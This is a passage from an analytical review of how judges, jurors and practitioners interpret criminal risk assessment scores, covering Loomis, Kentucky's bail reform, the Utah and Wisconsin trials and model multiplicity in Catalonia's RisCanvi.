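| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

The practitioners' initial estimates were too high in every case. Across the six cases, the average rate was 45%, and their average estimate fell from about 60% to 56% after they saw the rates. They changed 45% of their answers. In the second drug case, with the correct rate in front of them, their average answer was still almost twice that rate.

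Some of them may have thought that the details of a case made it an exception, as with Meehl's professor and his broken leg. That could be right for one offender, but it doesn't explain well why they overestimated the risk in all six cases, unless the cases happened to be unusually risky for their scores. The researchers warn that the cases may not have been typical. The study also had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so being asked again may have caused some of the small shift.

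The amount of detail about the score did not affect people's estimates, and showing the rates in a graph rather than a table hardly affected them. But people clearly preferred the full list of points to the score alone, and they ranked graphs above tables. An agency that asks practitioners which report they like best will therefore learn little about which one they will read correctly.

Readers who accept a percentage still have to decide what it means. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) gave pretrial cases to 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Each saw a risk of 30%, 40% or 50%, or a range from 30% to 50%. None of these versions changed their release decisions. Participants either interpreted the figure subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky.

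This disagreement differs from the one over Michael. If one officer reads "high" as 20% and another as 80%, they disagree about a fact, and at least one of them is wrong. Judges who both understand the risk to be 40% may disagree only about how much risk justifies detention, so a percentage at least makes clear what they disagree about. The result is less encouraging for Slobogin's proposal that experts give a range, since the range did not change decisions either.

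### Chances of success and "10 out of 100"

The phrasing of a percentage might also matter. Ruback and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Scurich and John that supports stating the chance of success, as Montana does. People were more willing to commit someone described as "26 percent likely to be violent" than someone described as "74 percent likely to be nonviolent", although the two mean the same thing.

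Frequencies can have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged how likely a patient was to be violent within six months of leaving hospital. *Maximizers’ Susceptibility to the Effect of Frequency vs. Percentage Format* reports that they saw more risk in "10 out of 100" than in "10%". Ruback and colleagues think this is probably because a frequency is easier to picture. A reader may imagine ten violent patients and forget the other ninety.

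In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (2023), Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues gave cases to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The cases varied in whether the risk was low or high, whether the defendant was black or white, whether the risk estimate described success or failure, and whether it was a percentage or a frequency. Neither choice of phrasing made an overall difference to the participants' recommendations. With about 120 people on each side of each comparison, the study could have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

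The study found that people were more likely to attach conditions to release when the risk level was high than when it was low, but only if the defendant was white. If other studies confirm this, a low score would do less to spare a black defendant from conditions than a white one, however well the court words it. Testing the instrument would not reveal this bias, because it would lie in how people use the score.

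Medicine has more experience with this problem. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* recommends percentages or frequencies out of 100, because people understand those best, but warns that frequencies can make a risk seem too large. It also says that tools must state the period a risk covers. A 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. Courts have the same problem, since OxRec covers one or two years and the published rates for Static-99R, which is used for sexual offenders, usually cover five. A judge who compares the two percentages without adjusting for this will overstate the sexual offender's short-term risk.

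### One set of levels for every instrument

Another remedy is to keep categories but give them the same meaning everywhere. The Council of State Governments' Justice Center, an American policy organisation, proposed five levels for this purpose. Hogan and Olver give the expected reoffending rates within two years:

| Level | Reoffending within two years |
|---|---|
| I | Under 5% |
| II | 5% to 30% |
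| III | 30% to 49% |
| IV | 50% to 84% |
| V | 85% or more |

Each level also comes with a description of the person's needs and a recommended amount of treatment and supervision. Earlier comparisons of instruments show why such levels are appealing. *Improving Our Risk Communication* (Blais, Babchishin and Hanson, 2021) cites a study in which researchers scored 468 sexual offenders on five instruments. Fewer than 5% of the men were "high" on all five or "low" on all five. For the rest, the result depended partly on which instrument an evaluator picked.

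Common levels have helped similar instruments agree. Blais and colleagues report that the Static-99R and the closely related Static-2002R agreed more often under the new levels than under their old labels. But in a study of 1,404 men imprisoned for sexual offences, Hogan and Olver found that the Static-99R and the VRS-SO put a man in the same level only slightly more than a third of the time. This is poor agreement, because two instruments would agree about a third of the time by chance if each put half of people in the middle level, 20% in each adjacent level and 5% in each outer level. The comparison is rough, since the men in this study may have been spread differently across the levels.

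The levels also lost some of their fixed meaning when developers adapted them. Sexual reoffending is too rare for anyone to reach the 85% rate of Level V, so the developers of the Static-99R dropped that level and split Level IV in two. A man with a score of 6 is now in Level IVb, the highest. In routine samples, 14.7% of men with that score reoffend sexually within five years, but a judge who had learned the original table would assume that at least 50% do so within two years.

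Something similar happened with an instrument that predicts reoffending of any kind, the outcome the levels were designed for. Blais and colleagues centred their middle level on a two-year rate of 21.6%, the average for people under supervision in Ontario, but the original table puts that rate in Level II. The system still gives evaluators a shared way to sort scores, but a level number without a stated rate has the same weakness as the word "high". These studies compared instruments with each other and did not test whether a judge who reads "Level III" thinks of the right percentage.

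### Jurors who had just decided a real case

Almost all of this evidence comes from decisions that affected nobody. The practitioners in Pennsylvania knew they were taking part in a simulation, and only about one in five of those invited completed it. The former jurors in Batastini and colleagues' study listened to a recording, heard no opposing expert and did not discuss the case with anyone.

Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, came much closer to real conditions by questioning 153 jurors from 14 commitment hearings in Texas just after they had reached a verdict. State law allowed commitment only if the man was "likely" to reoffend, but did not define the word. Among the jurors, 81.7% accepted a 15% chance of reoffending as "likely", and 53.6% accepted a 1% chance.

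In Texas, about 3.2% of sexual offenders leaving prison faced a new sexual charge within roughly five years. More than half of the jurors were therefore willing to call a man "likely to reoffend" even when his risk was below this average, a standard that almost every released sexual offender would meet.

Knighton and colleagues conclude that jurors think more about how bad the harm would be than about how probable it is. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to confine someone, but it isn't what "likely" usually means. The jurors were questioned after they had voted, so those who had voted to confine a low-risk man had a reason to say that a low risk is enough. This could also explain why jurors who had heard lower estimates at trial were more likely to accept 1%.

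Lawmakers could reduce this freedom by defining "likely". Iowa's law says it means "more likely than not", which would exclude a man with a 15% chance. Courts in some other states have done the opposite, and the highest court in Massachusetts has refused to attach any number to the word.

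## What does a group's rate say about one person?

Even if the law defined "likely" as a number, a defendant could object that the number is not about him. It is a rate among people who resemble him in a few recorded facts, only some of whom will reoffend.

Eric Loomis made this objection after a Wisconsin court used COMPAS in sentencing him. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a score built on group data denied him his right to an individual sentence. A defence expert had compared COMPAS to the ratings of car insurers, who know which groups of drivers are risky. Northpointe's own guide described risk assessment as "about predicting group behavior". The state's corrections department warned that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had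 never committed a violent offence.

The court ruled against Loomis. It held that judges may consider a score along with other information when reaching an individual sentence, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports to the judge must also warn that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".

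This warning is true if it means that nobody can tell which members of the group will reoffend. But if it means that the group's rate provides no information about a member, a judge would have no reason to look at the score. Route Fifty's *We use big data to sentence criminals* (2017) comes close to the second meaning when it argues that tools like COMPAS "cannot make predictions about individual defendants".

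### Judges reason from groups too

The usual reply is that judges also rely on groups. A judge who trusts Ray Dalton to come to court because he has a steady job is relying on how people with steady jobs tend to behave. That group is vaguer than the instrument's, and nobody has counted how often its members come to court.

A judge can, however, consider facts that the instrument ignores, such as Dalton's day in hospital. This is an advantage, but it only moves Dalton into the narrower group of people who missed court because they were ill. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) distinguishes "individualized" risk, the rate among people who share certain facts, from "individual" risk, one person's own chance. Instruments estimate only individualized risk.

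Choosing the group is itself a problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that a medical patient belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. Dalton also belongs to many groups. If police rearrest 30% of 22-year-old men, 45% of people with a pending shoplifting case and 25% of people with one missed hearing, all three rates are correct, and there is no special reason to treat any one of them as his risk. Combining more facts narrows the group, but a group that matched Dalton in every respect would contain only Dalton, whose outcome is not yet known.

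### May liberty depend on what other people did?

Better statistics cannot settle whether it is fair to judge a person by group data, the moral question that Eckhouse and colleagues put at the bottom of their three layers. Loomis raised a version of this question when he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. He cited a 1976 case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state offered evidence to justify the difference, but the US Supreme Court struck the law down, refusing to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups override equal protection.

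The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and that an instrument ignoring sex would misjudge both men and women. The second point is a good statistical argument, but it does not answer the moral objection, because a generalization about young men's drinking could also be accurate.

How the state uses the prediction matters a great deal. A sentence is partly a punishment, and how much punishment Loomis deserves doesn't depend on what other people did after their release. The court partly accepted this argument, calling risk assessment a poor fit for deciding the length of a sentence.

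Prevention is different. Imrey and Dawid describe a person with a 50% chance of attempting murder within the next week. The authorities would at least consider acting, although they could not predict whether the attempt would happen. Anyone who accepts this already lets other people's conduct count, since a figure like 50% has to come from experience with similar cases. The remaining disagreement is about how high the risk must be, how harsh the response may be and which facts may count. Unlike his sex, Loomis's 12 past arrests at least concern things police believed he had done, even if their weight in the score comes from other people's later behaviour.

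### A mistaken margin of error

Some critics argue on statistical grounds that a group's rate is almost meaningless when applied to one member. Hart, Michie and Cooke made this argument in 2007, using data on 608 violent offenders scored on an instrument with nine bands. In the fifth band, 35% of 116 people were violent again. The researchers put the margin of error at 27% to 44% for the group, but at 3% to 91% for one member.

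Imrey and Dawid show that the second range comes from misusing a formula. The formula uses the share of people who reoffended and the number of people observed to estimate a range for the group's true rate. The range widens as the number of people falls. Hart and his colleagues kept the 35% but changed the number of people from 116 to one. But the observed rate for one person can only be 0% or 100%, so 35% is impossible. Even with a sample of one, the formula would still estimate the group's rate, so it can't answer a question about one member.

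The rebuttal does not show that everyone in the band has a 35% risk. Imrey and Dawid describe two imaginary populations. In one, every person has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If researchers observe each person only once, both populations produce the same data, however large the sample.

### How much people in one band differ

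Observing people more than once can help show whether everyone in a risk band has the same risk. Suppose 400 people are in the same band, and courts release each of them twice. Their average chance of missing court is 35% each time. The table compares a band in which everyone has a 35% risk with one in which half have a 10% risk and half have a 60% risk.

| | Everyone at 35% | Half at 10%, half at 60% |
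|---|---|---|
| Miss court after the first release | 140 | 140 |
| Miss court both times | 49 | 74 |
| Miss court once | 182 | 132 |
| Never miss court | 169 | 194 |

A stated risk of 35% is perfectly calibrated for either band, and the first row is the same for both. The other rows differ because people in the mixed band more often do the same thing twice.

*Closer than they appear* (Lum, Dunson and Johndrow, 2021) applied this idea to about 463,000 arrests in Kentucky between mid-2014 and the end of 2018, all followed by release. The person missed at least one hearing in 20.7% of cases. Because many people appeared in the data more than once, the researchers could estimate each person's own tendency to miss hearings, in addition to using the usual facts about age, charge and record.

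The PSA's scores separated groups fairly well. In 2018, the share of people who missed court rose from 8% at a score of 1 to 36% at a score of 5, and was also 36% at a score of 6. But risk varied a great deal among people with the same facts. If their facts implied a typical risk of 20%, about a third of them had a risk below 10% or above 35%, by the study's estimates.

On average, a person's own risk had only a 25% chance of falling in the range that matched their PSA score. When the researchers formed new groups from their own model, the figure rose to 32% or 39%, depending on the method. These numbers sound worse than they are because some of the ranges are very narrow. A score of 2 covers risks of roughly 11% to 15%, so a person with a risk of 16% counts as misplaced. But some errors were larger. A person with a score of 6 had a 17% chance of belonging in the lower half of the scale.

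Watching the same person for longer would improve an estimate of their risk only slowly. For someone with a risk of about 20%, it would take around 100 releases to narrow the range of plausible values to ten percentage points.

These results assume that a person's unexplained tendency stays constant over time. In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) challenges the belief that individuals have a stable propensity to commit crime, pointing to changes in policing, lead exposure and the violence around them. If missing court also depends on such changes, a person's "own risk" may change over time. Lum and colleagues call the assumption their main limitation, but expect a more flexible model to make individual risks look even less certain.

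A court that cares only about totals can ignore how risk varies within a band. Detaining all 400 people in the invented band prevents 140 missed hearings after the first release, whether or not their risks are equal. The variation matters if the court can find out more about each person. In the mixed band, asking people why they missed earlier hearings might help separate those at 10% from those at 60%. No question would help in the uniform band, because everyone in it has the same risk. The variation also matters to anyone who thinks a 10% risk can never justify detention, because on that view detaining the mixed band would wrong 200 people, even if nobody could identify them.

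Lum and colleagues want courts to hear how uncertain an individual's placement is. Unlike the warning in *Loomis*, a statement of that uncertainty could include a number.

### RisCanvi and the 78 models

A person's predicted risk can also depend on which formula the developers happened to choose. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used data from prisons in Catalonia, Spain, to study how often this happens.

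Catalan prisons have used an instrument called RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner. Twenty are fixed, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 can change, such as education or drug use. Logistic regression turns these facts into a risk estimate, which is labelled "low", "medium" or "high" according to set cut-offs. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers on the prison staff consider the result when they evaluate a prisoner. Their evaluations inform rehabilitation plans and decisions about parole and prison conditions, and prosecutors have cited high scores to oppose release.

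The outcome is a return to prison within five years of release to serve a sentence for a new crime. This avoids relying on arrests, but it is hard to record because a person may also go back to prison for something he did before his first sentence, which does not count. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers at the Catalan justice department to turn the legal rules into a computer program. They corrected the program until its results matched the researchers' own, then checked it against known outcomes for releases from 2010 to 2015. The resulting data set covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with a reoffending rate of 39%, and is 17 times as large as the data behind the current version of RisCanvi.

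They then looked for simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, none of them negative, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. Starting from ten solutions, they searched for other models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher and whose errors fell more evenly across age, sex and nationality groups. They kept 78 models.

The 78 models weighted the same facts quite differently but mostly made the same predictions. For a random person released in 2019, the predictions of two randomly chosen models matched 91% of the time. All 78 predictions matched for nearly 70% of people. Most of the remaining people had scores near the cut-off, where a small change in the weights can reverse a prediction.

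### How bad the disagreement could have been

Equal accuracy does not guarantee this much agreement. Suppose two models each make three mistakes about ten people. If they are wrong about the same three, they agree about everyone. If they are wrong about different people, they disagree about six of the ten. Singh and Castillo proved a general lower limit on average agreement:

agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

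K is the number of models, μ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the fractional part of μ. If r of the K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree about that person. The models agree least when their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone.

For the two models above, K is 2 and both μ and δ are 0.6, so the limit is 40%. If 78 models were each wrong about 35% of people, agreement could be as low as 54%. The observed 91% was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people, so even unanimous agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

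Earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements about rehabilitation and fairness left fewer models to choose from. All their models were simple sums of the same 43 facts. Models of another type, or models that use other facts, might disagree more, as the case of Stern's patients suggests. Even where these 78 models agree, another equally accurate model might reverse a particular prisoner's result.

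### Giving each person the lowest risk

When the models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the lowest risk. A person then counts as a likely reoffender only if all 78 models predict that they will reoffend. Singh and Castillo tested this rule on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The middle column shows the average for single models from the first stage of their search.

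| | Current RisCanvi | Single new model | Lowest of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| False negative rate | 84.3% | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Correct predictions | 71.5% | 64.6% | 71.2% |

The current RisCanvi has the most correct predictions, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 71% of the time. RisCanvi missed more than four in five of the people who reoffended.

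Compared with a single new model, the lowest-risk rule would have wrongly predicted reoffending for about 200 fewer people and missed about 75 more people who reoffended. The rule is therefore better only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that range from 2.6 to 15, so by those estimates the single model is better.

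Singh and Castillo defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. The rule acts as an automatic appeal for prisoners, who usually cannot see how a model works and so cannot show that an equally good one would have given them a lower risk.

Part of the rule's success may have little to do with disagreement between models, since raising the cut-off on a single model would also reduce false positives. The study does not report that comparison, but the rule did slightly better than averaging the models' predictions or picking a model at random.

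The rule also makes leniency depend on how many models the analysts find. Adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency that expanded its set from 78 models to 500 would be at least as lenient as before, without learning anything more about its prisoners. To prevent this, an agency would have to fix the set of models in advance.

Singh and Castillo recommend the rule for punitive decisions, where an overestimate of risk harms the person being assessed. RisCanvi also helps staff plan rehabilitation, and it is based on a theory that more intensive help should be reserved for people at higher risk. Giving a prisoner the benefit of the doubt when planning his rehabilitation could therefore keep him off a programme he needs.

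## Do the labels change what judges decide?

A misleading score can harm a defendant only if someone acts on it. Garrett and Monahan argued in *Judging Risk* that the debate over risk instruments had neglected how judges and others use them in practice. The best evidence of that use comes from court records in Kentucky, randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah, and interviews with judges.

### Decision tables

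A risk label can affect a case even if the judge doesn't know what it means. Many courts, including those in New Orleans, use a decision table that gives a recommendation for each score or risk level. Ray Dalton's violence flag therefore counts against him whether the judge takes it to mean a 3% chance of violence or a 50% chance.

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, and from March 2011 to July 2013 it used a questionnaire worth up to 24 points. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, 0 to 5 points counted as "low risk", 6 to 13 as "moderate" and 14 or more as "high". From June 2011, the recommendation for everyone in the "low" and "moderate" bands was to set no money bail. Defendants with 14 points therefore missed out on that recommendation by a single point, which can hardly have made much difference to their risk. The cut-off between "low" and "moderate" had no effect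 on the recommendation.

Albright (2025) points out in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that many different recommendations can fit the same prediction. If Kentucky had ended its "moderate" band at 10 points, people who scored 11 to 13 would have lost their lenient recommendation without becoming riskier. A decision table therefore contains the kind of value judgement that Scurich objects to in risk labels.

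Judges don't have to follow the scores. In Cook County, they released almost 3,000 people who had the highest risk score for a new arrest. That number alone isn't enough to tell how much the scores mattered, because nobody knows how many of these people the judges would have released without the scores.

### Kentucky's 2011 reform

Kentucky's policy also required judges to consider the risk assessment. The economist Megan Stevenson was the first to study the policy's effects, and the American Constitution Society (2018) reports her main result. Before the change, 63% of "low" and "moderate" defendants were released before trial. Afterward, 67% were, an increase of four percentage points. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, the increase would have been 37 points, to 100%.

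Judges changed the type of bail more than these figures suggest. According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 points at first, but more than half of that gain had gone by 2016. Part of the difference between 13 points and four is probably due to people who were spared the expense of bail but would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show which part of the reform caused the change. Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation. Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, and the state did not change how it calculated them. The reform added the recommendation, which came with "low" and "moderate" cases but not with "high" ones.

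Albright compared how bail decisions changed in the two groups. Judges made lenient decisions 50% more often in "low" and "moderate" cases than they would have if those cases had followed the same trend as "high" ones. Comparing only people just below and just above the 14-point cut-off gave an increase of about 40%.

These estimates could be too high because some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the policy told them to consider them. For those judges, the reform introduced a prediction as well as a recommendation. Albright checked this at the cut-off between "low" and "moderate", where the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. If judges treated people on either side of that cut-off differently before the reform, they must have been paying attention to the labels. By this test, judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the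 remaining cases, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone had increased the use of lenient bail by 30% to 40% for people near the 14-point cut-off.

Another check covered only people charged with misdemeanours who had no pending cases, convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing about them from the label "low", but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

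Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the responsibility with the people who designed it. The results fit this theory, but they also fit a simpler one, that judges took the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Under either theory, moving a cut-off could change which defendants have to pay bail without changing any judge's opinion of their risk.

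### Overrides and race

Albright also found that Kentucky's judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. The Intercept described an earlier version of the research, published in 2019, in which judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and set cash bail if the defendant was black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had interpreted "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for black defendants.

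The records show what Kentucky's judges did, but not how they understood the label. The judges may also have seen facts about some defendants that the score left out. Still, the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the experiment about 15-year-old Michael, in which race did not significantly change how people responded to a risk label. Unlike the people in that experiment, the judges were deciding real cases.

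Judges can create or widen a racial gap if they override the same recommendation more often for one race than another. Suppose judges set no money bail for 40 out of 100 "moderate" defendants of each race. Once they see a recommendation against money bail, they set none for 60 out of 100 white defendants and 50 out of 100 black defendants. Both groups are better off, but there is now a ten-point gap. A researcher who tested only the instrument would miss this gap because it comes from how judges respond to the recommendation.

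### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In a randomised trial, chance determines which cases come with a risk assessment, so other reforms or changes in crime cannot explain a difference between the groups. The first such trial in a real court took place in Wisconsin and covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who received the PSA followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it, including across sex and race.

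A larger trial in Utah found a clearer effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges decided these cases from files, without a hearing. They read the charges and a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and could search for the defendant's criminal record online. For half of the defendants, chosen at random, the same judges also saw the PSA's scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation.

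Without the PSA, judges released 18.3% of defendants without requiring cash bail. With it, they released 23.6%. In a trial of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of even two points. Splitting the cases by recommendation shows where the change came from. The percentages are the share of defendants for whom judges required no cash bail, calculated from the trial's results:

| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
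|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Anything stricter | 15% | 16% |

A lenient recommendation therefore made judges somewhat more lenient, while a strict one made no visible difference, perhaps partly because judges who had not seen the strict recommendation were already refusing free release to 85% of those defendants. The table also does not show whether judges set higher cash bail or refused bail altogether. In a court that releases most people, a strict recommendation might do more harm.

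The results also show why a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of influence. Utah's judges matched the recommendation in about 42% of cases when they could not see it and in about 48% when they could. Its effect was therefore at most a few percentage points, but someone who knew only the 48% figure might conclude that it had determined nearly half of the decisions. The 70% figure from Wisconsin is weak evidence for the same reason.

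In Utah, judges were generally harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA with judges deciding alone and found the opposite. The PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than the judges' decisions did, which suggests that cash bail was recommended unnecessarily often. Whether defendants gain or lose when judges follow the PSA therefore depends on the court and its decision table as well as on the instrument.

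### What the trials could detect

In the Utah trial, about 16% of defendants whose judges had not seen the PSA were arrested again within two years, compared with about 17% of those whose judges had. That difference could easily be due to chance. The figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall in new arrests to an increase of about two for every 100 defendants, so the extra leniency may have increased new crime slightly, but not by a large amount.

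Violent crime is harder to study because it is rare. If 2% of defendants had a violent arrest, even a trial as large as Utah's would probably miss an increase to 2.5%. The Wisconsin trial was a fifth of that size. It would have missed a true difference of five percentage points roughly one time in three for an outcome that affects about 30% of people, so its null result doesn't rule out an effect of the size found in Utah.

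The trial may also have been too small to show how the PSA affected defendants with the violence flag, whom a misleading label could harm most. If a tenth of the defendants in Wisconsin had the flag, each half of the trial would have included about 95 of them. The PSA could then have changed their detention rate by ten points without the trial reliably detecting it.

The trials also tested scores and recommendations together. Neither trial compared judges who read "high risk" with judges who read "9%", so they cannot show how much harm the wording causes. In Utah, the same judges handled cases with and without the PSA, so they may have applied what they learned from it to the cases without it. If so, the trial understated the PSA's effect.

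### What would cash bail change?

Even a judge who interprets a risk score correctly may respond to it badly. Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does nothing, whereas a judge needs to know what difference cash bail would make. They sort defendants into four types:

| | No new arrest if the judge sets cash bail | New arrest if the judge sets cash bail |
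|---|---|---|
| No new arrest if released without it | Safe | Backlash |
| New arrest if released without it | Preventable | Hopeless |

People in the bottom row all count as high risk, but cash bail prevents a new arrest only for those in the "preventable" group. It causes a new arrest for people in the "backlash" group, perhaps because they lose their jobs after a few weeks in jail. A perfect risk score would still group "backlash" defendants with "safe" defendants, and "hopeless" defendants with "preventable" ones.

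Predictions of missed hearings have the same problem. The Kentucky manager of the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that her homeless clients come back to court when the organisation helps them. A score that predicts a defendant will miss a hearing without that help is of little use for predicting whether they would attend with it.

Nobody can observe how the same defendant behaves both with and without cash bail, so researchers have to estimate how common each type of defendant is. They also have to decide how bad needless bail is compared with a new arrest. Imai and colleagues varied these values and found that the worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the PSA rated better than decisions made without it. This is unsurprising, since the PSA made judges less likely to require cash bail. People who disagree about how bad needless bail is therefore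 cannot use the trial to settle whether the PSA improved decisions.

### The wider evidence

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk instruments have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the studies they selected are from the United States and were published between 2010 and 2025. Their search was not exhaustive, and they do not discuss the Utah trial.

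Their conclusion is fair if it refers to the number of people affected. In Utah, the PSA changed the decision for about one defendant in 19, and Kentucky's reform freed about one more person in every 25 it was meant to help. The effects look larger in relative terms. Utah's judges granted release without cash bail 29% more often when they had the PSA, which is close to the 30% to 40% increase that Albright attributes to Kentucky's recommendation.

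The review's other evidence is weaker. It cites a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where agencies used risk instruments. If courts would otherwise have locked up 40% of people, they would lock up about 30% instead, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction. The better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias. An agency that adopts an instrument often wants to reduce its prison population anyway, and it may change several other policies at the same time.

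Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that instruments affected racial groups differently, but they too found few good studies. Effects like the one in Kentucky could therefore occur in other places that nobody has studied closely enough.

Evidence from Virginia, where judges receive an instrument's advice at sentencing, is similar to Kentucky's. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from the advice, and that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they did. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice alone would explain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign of possible bias against people outside the judge's own group, though the cases may also have differed in ways the data did not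 record.

Overrides can improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some of them made better decisions than the instrument. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse than the instrument were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or be arrested. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits Meehl's point about the professor with the broken leg, that an exception improves a prediction only if the judge picks the right fact.

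Some lawyers fear that judges will follow the instruments automatically. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of this in the studies they reviewed. In both Virginia and Kentucky, the instruments' advice influenced judges less over time.

### How judges, staff and prosecutors use scores

Interviews help explain why the effects are so uneven. The sociologist Sino Esthappan asked judges in four US courts how they used risk scores. According to techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), some judges valued the scores because hearings often last less than five minutes and judges have little other information.

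Judges also considered their own reputations. When they believed a charge had more to do with poverty or addiction than with public safety, they often deferred to the score, because a mistake was unlikely to embarrass them. One judge described this as calling "balls and strikes", like a baseball umpire. This supports Albright's theory that judges respond to blame, but it also suggests that a recommendation that gives a judge some protection after a shoplifter fails to return may give much less after a released defendant kills someone.

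Interviews are limited because judges may not know, or may not admit, what influenced them. A judge who intended to release someone anyway could cite a low score as the reason, even though it didn't affect the decision.

Staff who prepare advice for judges may be more open to influence. Dutch probation officers, for instance, saw OxRec's result just before they recorded their own judgement, an arrangement that encourages them to adopt it. A judge may then read the officer's advice as an independent professional opinion, although it partly repeats the score.

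Singh and Castillo cite press reports from 2026 about several prisoners in Catalonia who had high RisCanvi scores. Evaluation teams had lowered the prisoners' risk ratings and given reasons, but prosecutors cited the original scores when they opposed parole. Singh and Castillo believe the instrument was never intended for this use. The reports do not establish how often this happened or whether it changed the outcome, but they do show that letting staff override a score is an incomplete safeguard if others can still use the original.

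People can also lose their freedom when a decision maker relies on a mistaken score. Singh and Castillo mention a 2017 investigation by the journalist and lawyer Rebecca Wexler, who found cases in which record-keeping errors contributed to prisoners being denied parole despite substantial progress. A few such cases would not show up in a study of average effects, however serious they were for the people involved.

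### Small effects, or selective ones?

If judges mostly ignore risk labels, much of the worry about the wording is misplaced, because misreading "high risk" would rarely change whom they detain. It would also undermine the case for using the instruments, because an instrument cannot improve decisions it doesn't affect.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) of what would happen if a machine-learning formula decided whom to release. Judges were releasing people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. Following the formula could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed hearings, by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Most of that gain disappears if judges adopt only a small part of the formula's advice, as in Kentucky. Such simulations therefore don't show what happens when a court merely gives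 its judges a score.

Labels can harm some defendants even when their average effect is small. Suppose a court has 500 defendants with minor charges and 500 with serious ones, and its judges would detain 100 from each group without scores. With scores, they defer to low ones in minor cases and detain only 70. In serious cases they disregard low scores but act on high ones, and detain 130. The court still detains 200 people, so comparing totals would show no effect, but 30 people are in jail because of their scores. If those scores were violence flags like Kentucky's, about 29 of the 30 would have had no violent arrest after release.

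The same kind of selection can harm one racial group even when the average across all defendants shows a benefit, as in the invented example of "moderate" defendants. Kentucky's records suggest that this is a realistic concern, but they don't show that the recommendation left black defendants worse off. Judges could have become more lenient towards them too, but less so than towards other defendants.

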